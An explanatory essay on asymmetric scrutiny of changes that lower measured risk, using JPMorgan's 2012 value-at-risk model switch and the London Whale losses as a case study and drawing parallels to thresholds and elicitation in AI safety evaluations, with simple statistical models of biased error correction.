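# Asymmetric scrutiny of changes that lower measured risk: JPMorgan's 2012 model and AI safety evaluation

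## What does it mean to change a measure of risk?

Asymmetric scrutiny means checking unwelcome results or changes harder than welcome ones. It becomes a problem wherever an organisation measures a danger that it hopes is small. Banks use statistical models to estimate their possible losses every day, and companies that build advanced AI systems test them for dangerous abilities. In both cases, a result on the wrong side of a threshold means lost money or delays, and the people affected often have a say in how the risk is measured. In January 2012, for instance, JPMorgan replaced a risk model while one of its units was over its risk limit, and the unit's reported risk halved.

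Measured risk is the figure or rating that a model or test produces. It can diverge from the actual danger, which nobody observes directly.

### Value at risk, limits and capital

Bank trading desks usually measure risk with value at risk (VaR), an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed only on a stated share of days. If a desk reports a 95% one-day VaR of $100 million, it should lose more than that on five days out of 100, or twelve or thirteen days in a year of about 250 trading days. A year with no such losses would suggest that the estimate was too high. VaR doesn't measure how far losses exceed the estimate, so a desk that loses $101 million on its worst days can have the same VaR as one that loses $2 billion on its worst day.

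To get the number, a bank might apply each of the last 500 days' price moves to its current positions, rank the 500 results and take roughly the 25th worst. Every step involves choices, such as whether to give recent days more weight and what price to use for a bond that rarely trades. Two competent analysts can get $100 million and $80 million for the same positions without either making a mistake.

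A risk limit is a ceiling on measured risk, and exceeding it should trigger a response. If this desk's limit is $95 million, its VaR of $100 million is over the limit. The traders then have to sell something, hedge (buy something that gains when their positions lose), or ask a senior manager for a temporary exception, all of which they would rather avoid.

Measured risk also helps determine how much capital the bank must hold. Capital is roughly the shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before anyone else loses. Regulators set the requirement as a share of risk-weighted assets (RWA), which are the bank's assets adjusted for risk, so that $1 billion of safe government bonds counts for less than $1 billion of risky loans. A bank with RWA of $100 billion and a requirement of 10% needs $10 billion of capital. If a new model lowers RWA to $90 billion, which can happen without any change in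 the assets, the bank needs only $9 billion and can use the other $1 billion to support new lending or pay it out to shareholders.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, in which central banks and supervisors agree on international rules, lets banks use their own models to calculate the part of RWA that covers trading positions. Its *Internal models approach* sets out the conditions, one of which is that the model's forecasts are consistent with the profits and losses that follow.

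### Why banks separate building from checking

A bank that gains from a low risk figure has a reason to let someone else review the model. Model validation is review by people independent of those who built the model and of those who gain from its results. The fullest American statement of the idea dates from 2011. Under the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's version, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024), validators should generally have no responsibility for developing or using the model and no stake in whether it passes. The builder remains an important source of information because they know the model best, but the bank should not treat them as an objective source or the only one.

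Regulators want models to face "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed people who can get a model changed. This takes incentives, competence and influence together, so independence alone is not enough to stop a bad model. A competent validator without authority can identify a model's flaws and be ignored. According to the FDIC, a bank that finds significant deficiencies should bar the model's use, or allow it only under very tight constraints, until it has resolved them.

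American regulators withdrew this text in April 2026, as Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports. The replacement, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), keeps effective challenge but puts less weight on where validators sit in the organisation and more on how rigorous their review is. It excludes generative and agentic AI models on the grounds that they are new and changing fast.

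### The counterpart in an AI company

In a bank, "model" means the instrument that measures risk, while in an AI company it means the system being measured. The counterpart of the bank's VaR model is therefore a safety evaluation, which tests whether an AI system has a dangerous capability or tendency, or whether its safeguards hold. The evaluation includes the tasks, the scoring rules and the effort that the testers put in.

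In a hypothetical case, a developer wants to know whether its new system could help someone break into company networks. Testers write 50 practice break-ins, let the system try each one once, and count 22 successes, a score of 44%. In its safety framework, a published policy, the developer had already set a capability threshold of 50%, the level of dangerous capability at which it said it would apply stronger safeguards or hold back a release. The score is below the threshold, so the release goes ahead on schedule.

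Then a colleague gives the system a better set of hacking tools and ten attempts at each task instead of one. Now it solves 29 of the 50, or 58%, and the framework calls for stronger safeguards first. The system is the same in both tests, but the second uses more elicitation, the effort made to get a model's best performance through prompting, tools, training or more attempts. The company wants to know what a determined attacker could get out of the system after release, so a test with weak elicitation understates the danger. But a real attacker may not have ten attempts and a tester to confirm which one worked, so the second score may overstate it.

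Real safety frameworks are less mechanical than this. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported "preliminary evidence" that a forthcoming system, Astra, "may meet" the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in the company's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Evaluators weigh several kinds of evidence against a written description of the threshold, which leaves them more room for judgement than a trader has when VaR is $100 million and the limit is $95 million.

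### Three ways for measured risk to fall

Suppose both organisations are over their limits, the desk with its VaR of $100 million and the developer with its score of 58%. Each can get back under its limit in three ways.

| | Trading desk (VaR $100m, limit $95m) | AI developer (score 58%, threshold 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| The danger falls | Traders sell positions, and VaR drops to $80m | The developer trains the ability out of the system, and the score drops to 40% |
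| The measure changes | A new VaR model gives $80m for the same positions | The developer removes tasks that it considers faulty, and the same system scores 45% |
| The limit moves | Senior managers raise the limit to $110m | The developer raises the threshold to 65% |

Raising the limit leaves the figure unchanged and changes only the rating, from "over" to "within". Anyone who reads only the rating cannot tell which of the three changes was made, and an organisation may well make two of them in the same week.

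A risk-lowering change is a change in how risk is measured or judged that makes measured risk fall, whether or not the danger has fallen. Changing the measure or moving the limit counts, but selling positions does not. The term implies no criticism. If the old VaR model overstated losses, or the discarded tasks had errors in them, the lower figure is the better one. Some changes of limit are also sensible, and organisations plan for them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, has a section on updating the framework and approving changes to it.

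A parallel run shows how much of a fall in measured risk comes from the change of measure. The bank runs the old and new methods on the same cases for a time and explains the differences. Suppose a desk's VaR was $100 million on Monday under the old model and is $70 million on Tuesday under the new one. The validators run Tuesday's positions through the old model as well and get $90 million. Trading therefore accounts for $10 million of the fall and the change of model for $20 million, which the bank then has to explain assumption by assumption. The FDIC adds a second test, in which the bank compares both models' forecasts with actual outcomes. If the adjusted model does no better than the original, it probably needs further work before it takes over.

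Rebasing means recalculating a limit or threshold after the measure has changed, so that it represents the same risk as before. If a new model gives $80 million wherever the old one gave $100 million, a limit of $95 million becomes $76 million, and a desk at $80 million is still over it. Whether the bank should rebase depends on why it set the limit at $95 million. If managers based it on the old model's usual output, they need to rebase it. If it was the most the bank could safely lose on an ordinary bad day, and the old model exaggerated losses, the limit can stay and the desk is within it. The same applies to a 50% threshold on a test that has become easier or harder.

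### Scrutiny without bad faith

These choices can lean one way without anyone cheating. Imagine an analyst who sees that the desk's VaR is $100 million, which is over the limit and up from $88 million the day before. She suspects a mistake, checks the inputs and finds that the system has counted one position twice. She removes the duplicate, the figure drops to $93 million, and she stops checking. Her correction is right. But she would not have checked the inputs if the first figure had been $93 million, and if the system had also left out a position, making VaR too low, that error would still be there. Corrections that are each right can lower a figure over time if people only look for errors when it is high.

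Bank regulators recognised the pattern in 2011. Business managers question a model's methods when they dislike the outcome, and the FDIC says this can be healthy because it makes developers explain their assumptions. But such challenges "tend to be asymmetric", because people are less likely to dispute a result that benefits them. Challengers also tend to focus on the parts of a model that affect their own measured performance or pay. Some users even take favourable results as a sign that the model is sound. In its 2026 text, the Federal Reserve still welcomes questions from business managers, particularly about unexpected outcomes, but it no longer includes the warning about asymmetry.

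An AI developer could face the same situation as the analyst. If a system scores 58% two weeks before launch, people go back to the transcripts to look for tasks it solved by an irrelevant shortcut. A score of 44% might deserve an equally long search for tasks the system failed because a tool crashed, but even people who care a great deal about safety may not do that search.

### Daily losses and rare harms

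A bank whose VaR model understates its risk can find out fairly soon. Suppose a new model cuts a desk's VaR from a correct $100 million to $50 million, although the danger has not changed. If daily results follow a bell curve centred on zero, losses will exceed the new figure on about one day in five, instead of the claimed one in twenty. In a month of 20 trading days, the bank should expect about four such losses instead of one. If the model were correct and the days were independent of each other, four or more would occur in fewer than two months out of a hundred.

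Banks routinely make this comparison, which is known as backtesting. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision requires a bank to compare its daily VaR, at the stricter 99% level, with 250 days of profit and loss. The bank must do this twice, once with its actual results and once with the results it would have had if it had held the previous evening's positions without trading. A correct model should have two or three exceptions, which are days when the loss exceeds VaR. With up to four exceptions, the bank is in the green zone, and a multiplier in its capital requirement is 1.50. With five to nine, it is in the amber zone, and the multiplier rises to between 1.70 and 1.92. With ten or more, it is in the red zone, and the multiplier is 2.00 if the supervisor still allows the model.

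This test catches large errors much better than moderate ones. If days are again assumed to be independent, a correct model will leave the green zone in about 11% of years by chance. A model whose VaR is exceeded twice as often as it should be will stay in the green zone in about 44% of years, so a modest understatement of risk can go unnoticed for a long time even with 250 observations.

The developer of an AI system has far less evidence for checking a measure of risk. A 95% VaR implies that losses will exceed it about 5% of the time, so a bank can count how often they do and compare. A score of 44% on a set of practice break-ins doesn't imply any particular rate of real harm. The harms that matter most here are also, we hope, very rare, which makes their rate hard to estimate from experience. If the chance of a catastrophe from some system is 1% a year, the probability of ten years without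 one is about 90%. If the chance is 0.1% a year, that probability is about 99%. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore barely help anyone tell which was true, even though one system is ten times as dangerous as the other.

Testers do get some feedback. Users may discover that a released system can do something the testers thought it could not, which shows that the elicitation was too weak. Incidents also provide information. In its August 2026 post, OpenAI named one involving the model-hosting company Hugging Face alongside the evidence about Astra. But a handful of incidents provides far less data than 250 daily observations a year.

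Banks face a milder form of this difficulty with models that forecast years ahead. The FDIC advises supplementary checks over shorter periods while the data accumulate. If a bank lacks the data to validate a model properly before first use, it should tell the model's users and senior management, and add other controls to compensate for the uncertainty. The bank will eventually see the actual losses on its loans. But if an AI developer drops a few tasks from a test and the score falls below the threshold, the months after release will most likely look the same whether or not dropping the tasks was justified.

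## Did JPMorgan check the model that cut its reported risk less closely?

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office (CIO) invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. The CIO's Synthetic Credit Portfolio was a large collection of credit derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default on their debts. The portfolio lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012. Newspapers called the affair the London Whale, after the nickname of the trader whose bets were big enough to move the market.

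Most of the evidence on how the CIO measured its risk comes from two investigations. JPMorgan's task force reported in January 2013. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations followed in March with *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, which draws on the bank's emails and interviews with its staff. Several of the London traders declined to talk to the subcommittee, so the record is better on what people did than on why. Both teams started from a huge loss and looked for what had made the risk figures too low. They had little cause to look for errors that made the figures too high.

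### Two weeks in January 2012

At the start of 2012 the VaR limit was $125 million for the whole bank and $95 million for the CIO. (A bank's VaR is normally less than the sum of its units' VaRs, because the units rarely have their worst days together.) On 16 January the growth of the credit portfolio pushed both the CIO and the whole bank over their limits, in a breach that lasted four days.

The traders could have sold positions, but the bank raised its limit first. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, and the bank's chief risk officer approved a temporary firm-wide limit of $140 million, to run until the end of the month. By then the CIO expected to have a new VaR model, which staff forecast would cut the unit's VaR by 44%. According to JPMorgan's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), a set of slides from that July, the bank raised the limit "in anticipation of lower VaR".

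The new model came into use at the end of January, and the CIO's VaR fell by 50%. The unit was back under its limit without having to sell anything. Its traders were trying to reduce the portfolio's capital requirement without selling at a loss, so they kept adding positions that were supposed to offset the old ones. By the end of March, the portfolio's face value had roughly tripled to $157 billion.

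Meanwhile, the CIO's limit stayed at $95 million. If the bank had lowered it in proportion to the forecast fall in VaR, the limit would have been about $53 million. Using the 50% fall, it would have been $47.5 million. The bank first reported that the CIO's VaR averaged $67 million in the first quarter, which was within the $95 million limit but well above either lower one. In May, after going back to the old model, it restated the average as $129 million, which was above $95 million. So under both models, the CIO's average VaR for the quarter exceeded a limit representing the same level of risk as in January.

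Leaving the limit alone could be justified if the old model had overstated losses. But with the limit unchanged, the new model let the CIO hold positions with an old-model VaR of up to $190 million, twice what the limit had allowed a month earlier. The change of model therefore amounted to a large decision about how much risk to take.

Apart from the breach, the CIO had another reason to want lower figures, because management had asked it to reduce its RWA. The subcommittee found a plan to cut RWA by $13 billion, with $7 billion coming from model changes and only $2 billion from smaller positions. At a capital requirement of 10%, the $7 billion would free $700 million of capital without selling any contracts. This isn't improper on its face, since a model that overstates risk ties up capital for no benefit, and new Basel rules meant that banks were rebuilding their models anyway. But the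 CIO was already counting on the $7 billion, so it had a strong interest in the reviewers' decision.

### How the bank reviewed the new VaR model

A mathematician in London developed the new model. According to the task force, he had never built a VaR model before. He reported to a manager of the portfolio whose risk the model would measure. The main protection was therefore the bank's Model Review Group, which had to approve the model before use. JPMorgan calls the group "independent" in its slides.

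The author had written that his method tended to give higher figures. In use, it gave figures about half as large as the old model's, and he later told the Senate's investigators that he did not know exactly why. This is the strongest evidence of a poor review, because anyone who compared his description with the forecast of a 44% reduction could have seen the contradiction in January.

The forecast of a 44% fall also suggests that the bank had already done the easier half of a parallel run, which is to run both models on the same positions. The harder half is to explain the difference, and the author's answer to the investigators suggests that the bank never did this. Without an explanation, the reviewers could not tell whether the old model had overstated the risk or the new one understated it.

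They were also short of time. The temporary limit would expire on 31 January, and the author's manager urged him to keep pressing the validators. The task force concluded that this pressure may have made the group more willing to overlook flaws. It also found that the group had asked for only limited backtesting and had not examined the results closely enough.

The review group did find some of the defects. *The Importance of Excel* (Kwak, 2013) describes how the model ran on a series of spreadsheets, with staff copying data from one to the next by hand. The model also kept the prices of some rarely traded contracts the same from day to day, when it should have estimated them from similar contracts that did trade. The unchanging prices lowered the measured volatility and therefore the VaR. The group approved the model anyway, but said that the CIO should automate it and correct the pricing.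 After the losses, the group discovered that the CIO had not automated it.

Under guidance that American regulators had published less than a year earlier, a model with significant defects should have been kept out of use or tightly constrained. The Model Review Group asked for repairs to be made later, and the model went straight into use for its most important purpose, deciding whether the CIO was over its limit. A cautious reviewer could have kept the old model in use for checking the limit for another month or two while the CIO repaired the new one, but the unit would then have been in breach when the temporary limit expired.

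### The forecast of a $6.3 billion loss

A few weeks later, the CIO received an unwelcome risk figure, the Comprehensive Risk Measure (CRM), calculated by a quantitative team outside the CIO. The new Basel rules introduced the CRM for portfolios of this kind. It estimates the loss that a portfolio should have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding over a year, which is a longer period and a much rarer event than VaR covers.

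For the credit portfolio the measure came to $6.3 billion, two or three times the earlier results. The CIO's senior market risk officer wrote that the figures looked like "garbage". When the CIO challenged the calculation, the head of the quantitative team replied that the portfolio itself accounted for the rise, because between January and February the CIO had sold another $33 billion of credit protection, agreeing to pay out if the companies concerned defaulted. The traders kept adding to the portfolio in March.

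It was reasonable for the CIO to question a CRM figure that had at least doubled within weeks, because the measure was new and new measures often have faults. But the CIO made no similar objection when its VaR halved, even though the model's author could not fully explain the drop. The people who produced the CRM figure could say where the increase came from, and anyone could check their explanation against the CIO's trading records.

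### Why a loss of $6.2 billion doesn't prove the measure right

The portfolio then lost at least $6.2 billion, within 2% of the $6.3 billion estimate that the CIO had dismissed. The estimate was probably too low rather than accurate, because it was for the loss in a one-in-a-thousand year. If it had been exactly right, the chance of a loss of about that size in 2012 would have been roughly 0.1%.

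The CIO also added to the portfolio after the calculation, and then had to exit positions that were very large for their market while other traders knew what it held. Some of the loss came from these later trades, which a measure of the risk in February's positions could not have included, so the two numbers are close mostly by luck.

One year's loss is very little evidence that the $6.3 billion figure was accurate, but it is some evidence against the CIO's complaint that the figure was much too high. If the correct figure had been $2 billion or $3 billion, in line with earlier results, a loss of $6.2 billion should have been even rarer. The growth of the portfolio weakens this argument too, since a larger portfolio can lose more, but it doesn't reverse it.

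The CIO could have taken the figure seriously without believing it was accurate to the nearest billion. If its staff had thought there was even a one in four chance that the figure was roughly right, that would have justified pausing trading while they checked.

### Was the old VaR model too conservative?

The best defence of the new VaR model is that the old one was wrong. The task force found that the new model's author, his manager and the CIO's risk staff all thought the old model too conservative, giving higher figures than the positions deserved. (This is hard to reconcile with the author's statement that his own method tended to give higher figures.) They had an interest in lower figures, but they also had evidence. One of the modellers said that no daily loss had exceeded VaR in a year, when losses should exceed a 95% VaR on 12 or 13 days.

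If days are independent, a correct model has about a three-in-a-million chance of going 250 trading days without an exception. Real losses tend to cluster, which makes a year without exceptions more likely, but probably not by enough to explain the old model's record.

The same arithmetic shows roughly how much the old model may have overstated VaR. If daily results follow a bell curve centred on zero, a VaR that is 25% too high would go a whole year without an exception less than 1% of the time. A VaR that is 50% too high would do so about 18% of the time, and one that is double the correct figure about 88% of the time. The record is therefore easy to reconcile with an old model that gave double the correct figure, and a replacement that halved VaR was not absurd. Someone at the CIO could have compared the new figures with that year's results and sincerely thought they were about right.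 This would also explain why nobody was very curious about the fall in VaR.

But the old model's flaws don't show that the new one was accurate. The year without exceptions came from an earlier, smaller portfolio, while the CIO was about to use the new model on one that was growing fast and changing in composition. Daily profits and losses on rarely traded contracts also depend on the prices staff assign them, and if those prices hardly move, few days will show a large loss. This may partly explain why the old model had no exceptions.

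As a fairer test, the reviewers could have calculated the new model's VaR for each day of that same year and counted the losses that exceeded it. There should have been about a dozen if the lower figures were right. Thirty or forty would have shown that the new model's VaR was too low, and none would have been a reason to think that even the new figures were too high. The task force's criticism of the backtesting suggests that the bank did too little of this testing to know whether the new figures were right.

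After the losses, the reviewers also found that one spreadsheet divided by the sum of two rates when the author had meant to divide by their average. This error likely halved the measured volatility, so at least part of the fall in VaR came from a mistake rather than a better method. The bank's restated average of $129 million may not be correct either, because it comes from the model that may have been too conservative. The correct VaR for the first quarter could be between the two published figures or outside them.

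### What the regulator and the public heard

The bank told the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, that the CIO was over its limit and that a new model would cut the unit's VaR by 44%. The regulator raised no concern.

This makes deliberate concealment of the model less likely, since people who want to hide a flattering number don't usually announce its effect beforehand. It also means that a second set of checkers, with no bonus at stake, heard of a very large fall in measured risk during a breach and let it pass. Perhaps the supervisors accepted the bank's claim that the old model was too conservative, or perhaps they saw no reason to ask questions when told that a breach would soon end. We can't call their silence asymmetric without knowing how they handled a bank that reported a 44% rise, but it shows that telling the regulator was a weak safeguard.

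Investors did not learn of the model change until May. The bank's former chief financial officer argued that it had no duty to disclose the change earlier, according to *JPMorgan Tells SEC New VaR Model Didn't Require Prior Disclosure*, a news story that the campaign group Better Markets reposted. He called it an "interim change" and said that, because the bank had already reversed it by the time it filed its quarterly report, there had legally been no model change. Whatever the merits of this argument under securities law, the bank used the model for the part of the year that mattered, while the traders were building up the portfolio.

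On 10 May the bank disclosed that the portfolio had lost about $2 billion since the start of the second quarter. The SEC, the US securities regulator, found that first-quarter losses had gone undetected partly because the CIO's checks on its traders' prices were ineffective. The bank faced penalties in several countries, including one of £137.6 million in Britain under the FCA's *Final Notice* (2013).

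### From two reviews to a claim about scrutiny

The two reviews look very different side by side.

| | New VaR model | Comprehensive Risk Measure |
|---|---|---|
| What people were judging | A new method of calculation | One result of a measure |
| Effect on the figure | VaR fell by 50% | The possible loss rose to $6.3 billion, two or three times earlier results |
| Effect on the CIO | Back under its limit | Pressure to hold more capital or smaller positions |
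| Explanation for the change | The author did not know exactly why | $33 billion of extra protection sold |
| Response | Hurried approval, with repairs to follow | Challenge and dismissal |

The contrast suggests that the CIO's people were more demanding when they disliked a number, but it is far from a controlled comparison. A proper test would have the same reviewers assess two model changes of similar size, one that raised measured risk and one that lowered it. JPMorgan's case has one model change and one result, and different people judged them. The Model Review Group approved the VaR model, while the CIO itself dismissed the CRM result. As far as the published record shows, no single person applied a lenient standard to the VaR model and a strict one to the CRM result.

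Kwak inferred asymmetric scrutiny from this episode in February 2013, a month before the Senate's report came out, by imagining that the spreadsheet error had gone the other way. If the model had doubled its estimate of volatility instead of halving it, he reasoned, VaR would have been higher and the CIO could not have placed such large bets. The bank's analysts would then have checked the model and found the mistake. He wrote that errors that lower VaR are the ones that "slip through the cracks".

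Kwak's thought experiment is persuasive, but it rests on incentives, and he has no example of a bank catching an error that overstated its risk. The closest example is the CRM, which produced an unwelcome figure of $6.3 billion that people immediately tried to find fault with. That fits his prediction that unwelcome results get more scrutiny, but it doesn't confirm that the scrutiny finds real mistakes, because the figure seems to have reflected real positions.

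In International Business Times' *JP Morgan Earnings*, Michael Cavanagh, who led JPMorgan's task force, blamed "sloppy implementation" and calculation mistakes. The work was certainly sloppy, but a careless team should make errors in both directions, and the two that Kwak describes, the frozen prices and the wrong division, both lowered VaR. Two errors are weak evidence, since both would lower VaR one time in four if each were equally likely to raise or lower it. The reviewers who found the second error were also examining a model that had just failed to predict enormous losses, so they may have been looking for errors that lowered VaR. Both explanations could also be true, because a careless team could make errors in both directions and then miss more of those that lower VaR by checking them less closely.

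The deadline could also explain much of the lighter scrutiny. The Model Review Group might have rushed any model that the CIO needed by 31 January, but the CIO needed this one by then because it lowered VaR. Nobody would have put the same pressure on the reviewers to approve a model that raised VaR by 44% and made the breach worse. If the deadline was the cause, the reviewers need not have preferred either result, and scrutiny would differ because models that lower VaR are more likely to have deadlines.

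JPMorgan used at least four models for this portfolio between January 2012 and April 2013, according to a news story that Better Markets' *JPMorgan Switches Risk Model Again After Whale Loss* (2013) reproduces. One of the switches, the return to the old model in May 2012, raised measured risk. But the bank made that switch after the losses and already knew the model, so even a full record of the review would be hard to compare with January's. Internal files on ordinary model changes, from years when nothing went wrong, would be more informative.

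JPMorgan almost certainly checked the new VaR model too lightly, given what its own task force found. It probably would have looked harder at a model that doubled the CIO's VaR, although nothing in the record proves this. The subcommittee thought the danger serious enough to recommend that regulators investigate models that substantially lower measured risk. Kwak went further and argued that banks' VaR figures in general must be too low, since the errors that survive are mostly ones that traders have no reason to complain about. He added that nobody can say how much too low the figures are, because nobody knows how large or how common these errors are.

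## How can correct fixes add up to a biased measurement?

In Kwak's argument, measured risk can end up too low even if every correction is right, as long as people miss more of the errors that lower it than of those that raise it. Ferman and Finamor (2025), in *There must be an error here!*, describe the same problem in the computer code behind economics research. If the chance of finding a coding error depends on the result it produces, the remaining errors bias results in one direction, even when the researchers mean well. Errors that remain for reasons unrelated to the result make results more scattered but don't bias them.

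Suppose a trading desk's correct VaR is $100 million, or 100 points, and its limit is 95 points. The error sizes and detection rates below are invented to show how large the bias could be.

### Searching harder for one kind of flaw

Suppose the desk's VaR model has twenty flaws. Ten each raise VaR by 5 points and ten each lower it by 5, so they cancel out and the model gives the correct figure, 100. Because the desk is over its limit, its staff look hard for reasons the figure might be too high. They find 80% of the flaws that overstate risk and 30% of the flaws that understate it, and they correctly fix every flaw they find.

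Eight of the repairs lower VaR by a total of 40 points and three raise it by a total of 15, so VaR falls from 100 to 75. The model now has nine flaws instead of twenty, but its VaR estimate, which was exactly right before the repairs, is 25 points too low.

In general, let O be the total overstatement from one kind of flaw and U the total understatement from the other. If reviewers find a share p of the first and a share q of the second, the bias they should expect to remain is

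(1 − p)O − (1 − q)U

In this example, the expected bias is 0.2 × 50 − 0.7 × 50, or −25. If the reviewers had found only 30% of each kind, it would have been zero, so the bias comes from searching harder for one kind than for the other.

The same lopsided search can help if the model's VaR starts out too high. With fifteen flaws that overstate risk and five that understate it, VaR begins 50 points too high, and the lopsided search leaves it only 2.5 points too low on average. A search that found 55% of each kind would leave it 22.5 points too high. JPMorgan's staff were in effect claiming that their VaR started out too high when they called the old model too conservative.

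Under the same formula, a small gap in detection causes little bias. The gap was about 1.4 percentage points in Ferman and Finamor's experiment, which tested surprising results rather than unwelcome ones. In the balanced model, a gap of that size would leave VaR 0.7 points too low.

The flaws can differ in size, but if reviewers find large ones more easily, p and q have to be shares of the total error rather than of the number of flaws. Whether reviewers find the flaws independently affects the spread of outcomes more than the average. If they do, the balanced model ends up too low about 99% of the time. If instead all the flaws of one kind share a cause, so that reviewers find all ten or none, the average bias is still −25, but the model is 50 points too low 56% of the time, right 38% of the time and 50 points too high 6% of the time.

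The formula also assumes that the effects of separate flaws add up, which isn't always true. In a safety evaluation, if a broken tool makes the system fail a task, an over-generous scoring rule for that task has no effect until someone repairs the tool. The effect of each repair then depends on which repairs came before it. A score also can't go below 0% or above 100%, which limits the combined effect of large errors.

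### Approving changes more easily in one direction

Bias can also enter when people decide which changes to adopt. Suppose the desk's current VaR is right and staff propose adjustments to the model. Each adjustment has an error drawn from a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of s, so the proposals are wrong by varying amounts but don't lean either way. Risk-lowering changes pass review with probability b and risk-raising ones with probability a. The expected drift in VaR per proposal is

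(a − b)s / √(2π)

With s = 20 points, errors in either direction average about 16 points, and half the proposals go each way. If a = 0.4 and b = 0.9, the risk-raising proposals add 0.5 × 0.4 × 16, or 3.2 points, and the risk-lowering ones subtract 0.5 × 0.9 × 16, or 7.2. VaR therefore drifts down by about 4 points per proposal. After five proposals, all made in good faith, it is 20 points too low on average.

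Reviewing all proposals alike isn't enough to prevent this. Suppose reviewers pass 65% of proposals in both directions, but staff who want a lower figure propose seven risk-lowering changes for every three risk-raising ones. The drift is again about 4 points per proposal.

This model assumes that reviewers respond only to the direction of a change, not its quality. Competent reviewers would reject many of the large errors, which would shrink the drift. Real proposals also contain improvements. If the old VaR was too high, risk-lowering changes would tend to be better, and a higher pass rate for them could be fair. Correlation between proposals doesn't change the average drift but makes extreme outcomes more common. If each proposal replaces the whole calculation instead of adjusting it, old errors don't accumulate, but the desk can still keep trying new models until one gives a figure it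 likes.

### Stopping when the figure is low enough

Suppose the desk recalculates its VaR from scratch, and each attempt has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 6 points. Since the right figure is 100, each attempt has about a 20% chance of landing below 95 by error alone. If each attempt has a chance c of doing so, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

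1 − (1 − c)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 20% chance of producing a figure below the limit, the chance that at least one of five independent attempts does so is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. For ten attempts, it is 89%. If the desk reports the first figure below the limit, that figure will be about 92 on average.

The chance depends heavily on whether the errors are independent. If all five attempts use the same faulty prices and so have the same error, the chance stays at 20%. If staff learn from each attempt which choices lower the figure, the chance can exceed 67%.

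The same thing can happen with correct fixes. In the model with ten flaws in each direction, suppose reviewers are equally good at finding both kinds and repair them in random order. If they repaired all twenty, VaR would return to 100. But if they stop as soon as it reaches 95, they will stop early ten times out of eleven. In half of all cases, they will stop after the first repair.

According to *Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics*, experimenters often compare their result with accepted theory, look for a bug if the two disagree, and keep fixing bugs until they agree. The mistake is to stop looking then, rather than when they believe they have dealt with all the substantial errors. In *Measurement of Ωm, ΩΛ from a blind analysis of Type Ia supernovae*, Conley and colleagues (2006) point out that publication gives research a natural end. The measurement is therefore biased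 if the value of the result has any influence on when the analysis stops.

### What a limit adds

A limit makes each of these problems worse because most of the reward for lowering the figure comes from getting under the limit. If the limit is 95, a fall in VaR from 96 to 94 means the traders no longer have to sell anything, while a fall from 86 to 84 changes very little. Staff therefore have a strong reason to look for overstatement when VaR is just above the limit, and much less reason once it is below. A change that would end a breach also comes with a deadline and people who want it approved, as JPMorgan's new VaR model did.

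Near a limit, even a small error can change what the organisation does. If the correct VaR is 100, which breaches the limit, an understatement of 6 points produces an acceptable 94. The desk can then add positions until its reported VaR is back at 95. If its model understates VaR by 25 points, the correct figure is then 120.

Figures above a limit are still worth checking because some are there only because of an error, so overstatement is more common among them than among figures below the limit. Understatement is more common just below the limit for the same reason, but a desk has little incentive to check those figures.

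### Why each change can look fine on its own

A validator who examined the eleven repairs from the first example one at a time would rightly approve them all. The bias comes from the seven flaws that understate risk, which aren't in the file because nobody has found them.

Counting the repairs doesn't show whether the search was biased either. Eight repairs lowered VaR and three raised it, but an even-handed search could produce the same record. If a model had sixteen flaws that overstate risk and six that understate it, reviewers who found half of each would also make eight repairs that lower VaR and three that raise it. VaR would then be 25 points too high instead of 25 points too low. A commenter on *Error detection bias in research*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that people who fix many errors in one direction should fix just as many in the other. For the second model, this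 would push VaR even further above the right figure.

Particle physicists have noticed bias by looking at many results together. Measurements at two accelerators, LEP and the SLC, agreed with each other and with theory much more closely than their error margins would suggest. *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* says that close agreement across measurements can be suspicious, but that it doesn't justify a negative conclusion about any single measurement.

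Auditors have to check whether managers correct errors selectively. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets standards for audits of companies listed in the United States. Under its *AS 2810*, auditors keep a running list of the errors they find, apart from trivial ones, and give managers a chance to correct them. If managers correct the errors that hold earnings down but leave those that inflate them, that is an example of management bias, so auditors have to find out why managers left any error uncorrected. Auditors also have to consider whether there is bias when every estimate in the accounts is reasonable but they all lean the same way. The list helps auditors notice selective correction, but it can't include errors that nobody found.

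An outsider who wanted to detect the bias in a risk measure would need more than the file on each approved change.

| Source of bias | What the outsider would need |
|---|---|
| One-sided search | The share of each kind of flaw that reviewers find, for instance from a trial with known flaws planted in both directions |
| One-sided approval | Every proposal, including rejected and abandoned ones, with its effect on measured risk and an independent view of its merits |
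| Stopping at a welcome figure | Every version that staff calculated, in order, with its result and the reason they stopped |

Even with these records, a single organisation may not provide enough cases. In the approval example, VaR is 20 points too low on average after five proposals, but the standard deviation is about 35 points, so more than a quarter of such organisations would have a VaR that is too high. Approval rates are more informative. Suppose a regulator sees ten proposals of each kind, and nine risk-lowering changes pass but only four risk-raising ones. If both kinds were equally likely to be approved, a gap at least that large in that direction would occur about 3% of the time. But the risk-lowering proposals may have been better, so the regulator also needs an independent view of their merits.

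### Is it just good practice to check surprises harder?

Reviewers could reply that they have limited time and should spend it on the figures most likely to be wrong. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on evidence, supports this. Suppose a desk's VaR calculation contains a serious input error on 5% of days. Half of these errors produce a figure well outside the usual range, while a correct calculation does so only 2% of the time. The chance of an error is then about 57% when the figure is unusual and under 3% when it isn't.

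Some scientists reject this reasoning. In blind analysis, researchers hide the final result from themselves until they have settled the method. According to *Considerations in the Interpretation of Cosmological Anomalies* (2014), this practice starts from the idea that a measurement's value contains no information about whether it is correct. That is too strong as a general rule, since a test score of 140% is certainly wrong. But if people search for errors only when a result surprises them, they will tend to miss errors that bring the result close to what they expected. Even when surprise is a good guide to where to look, the final figure can still be biased towards the reviewers' expectations, and a careful Bayesian would allow for that bias when using the figure.

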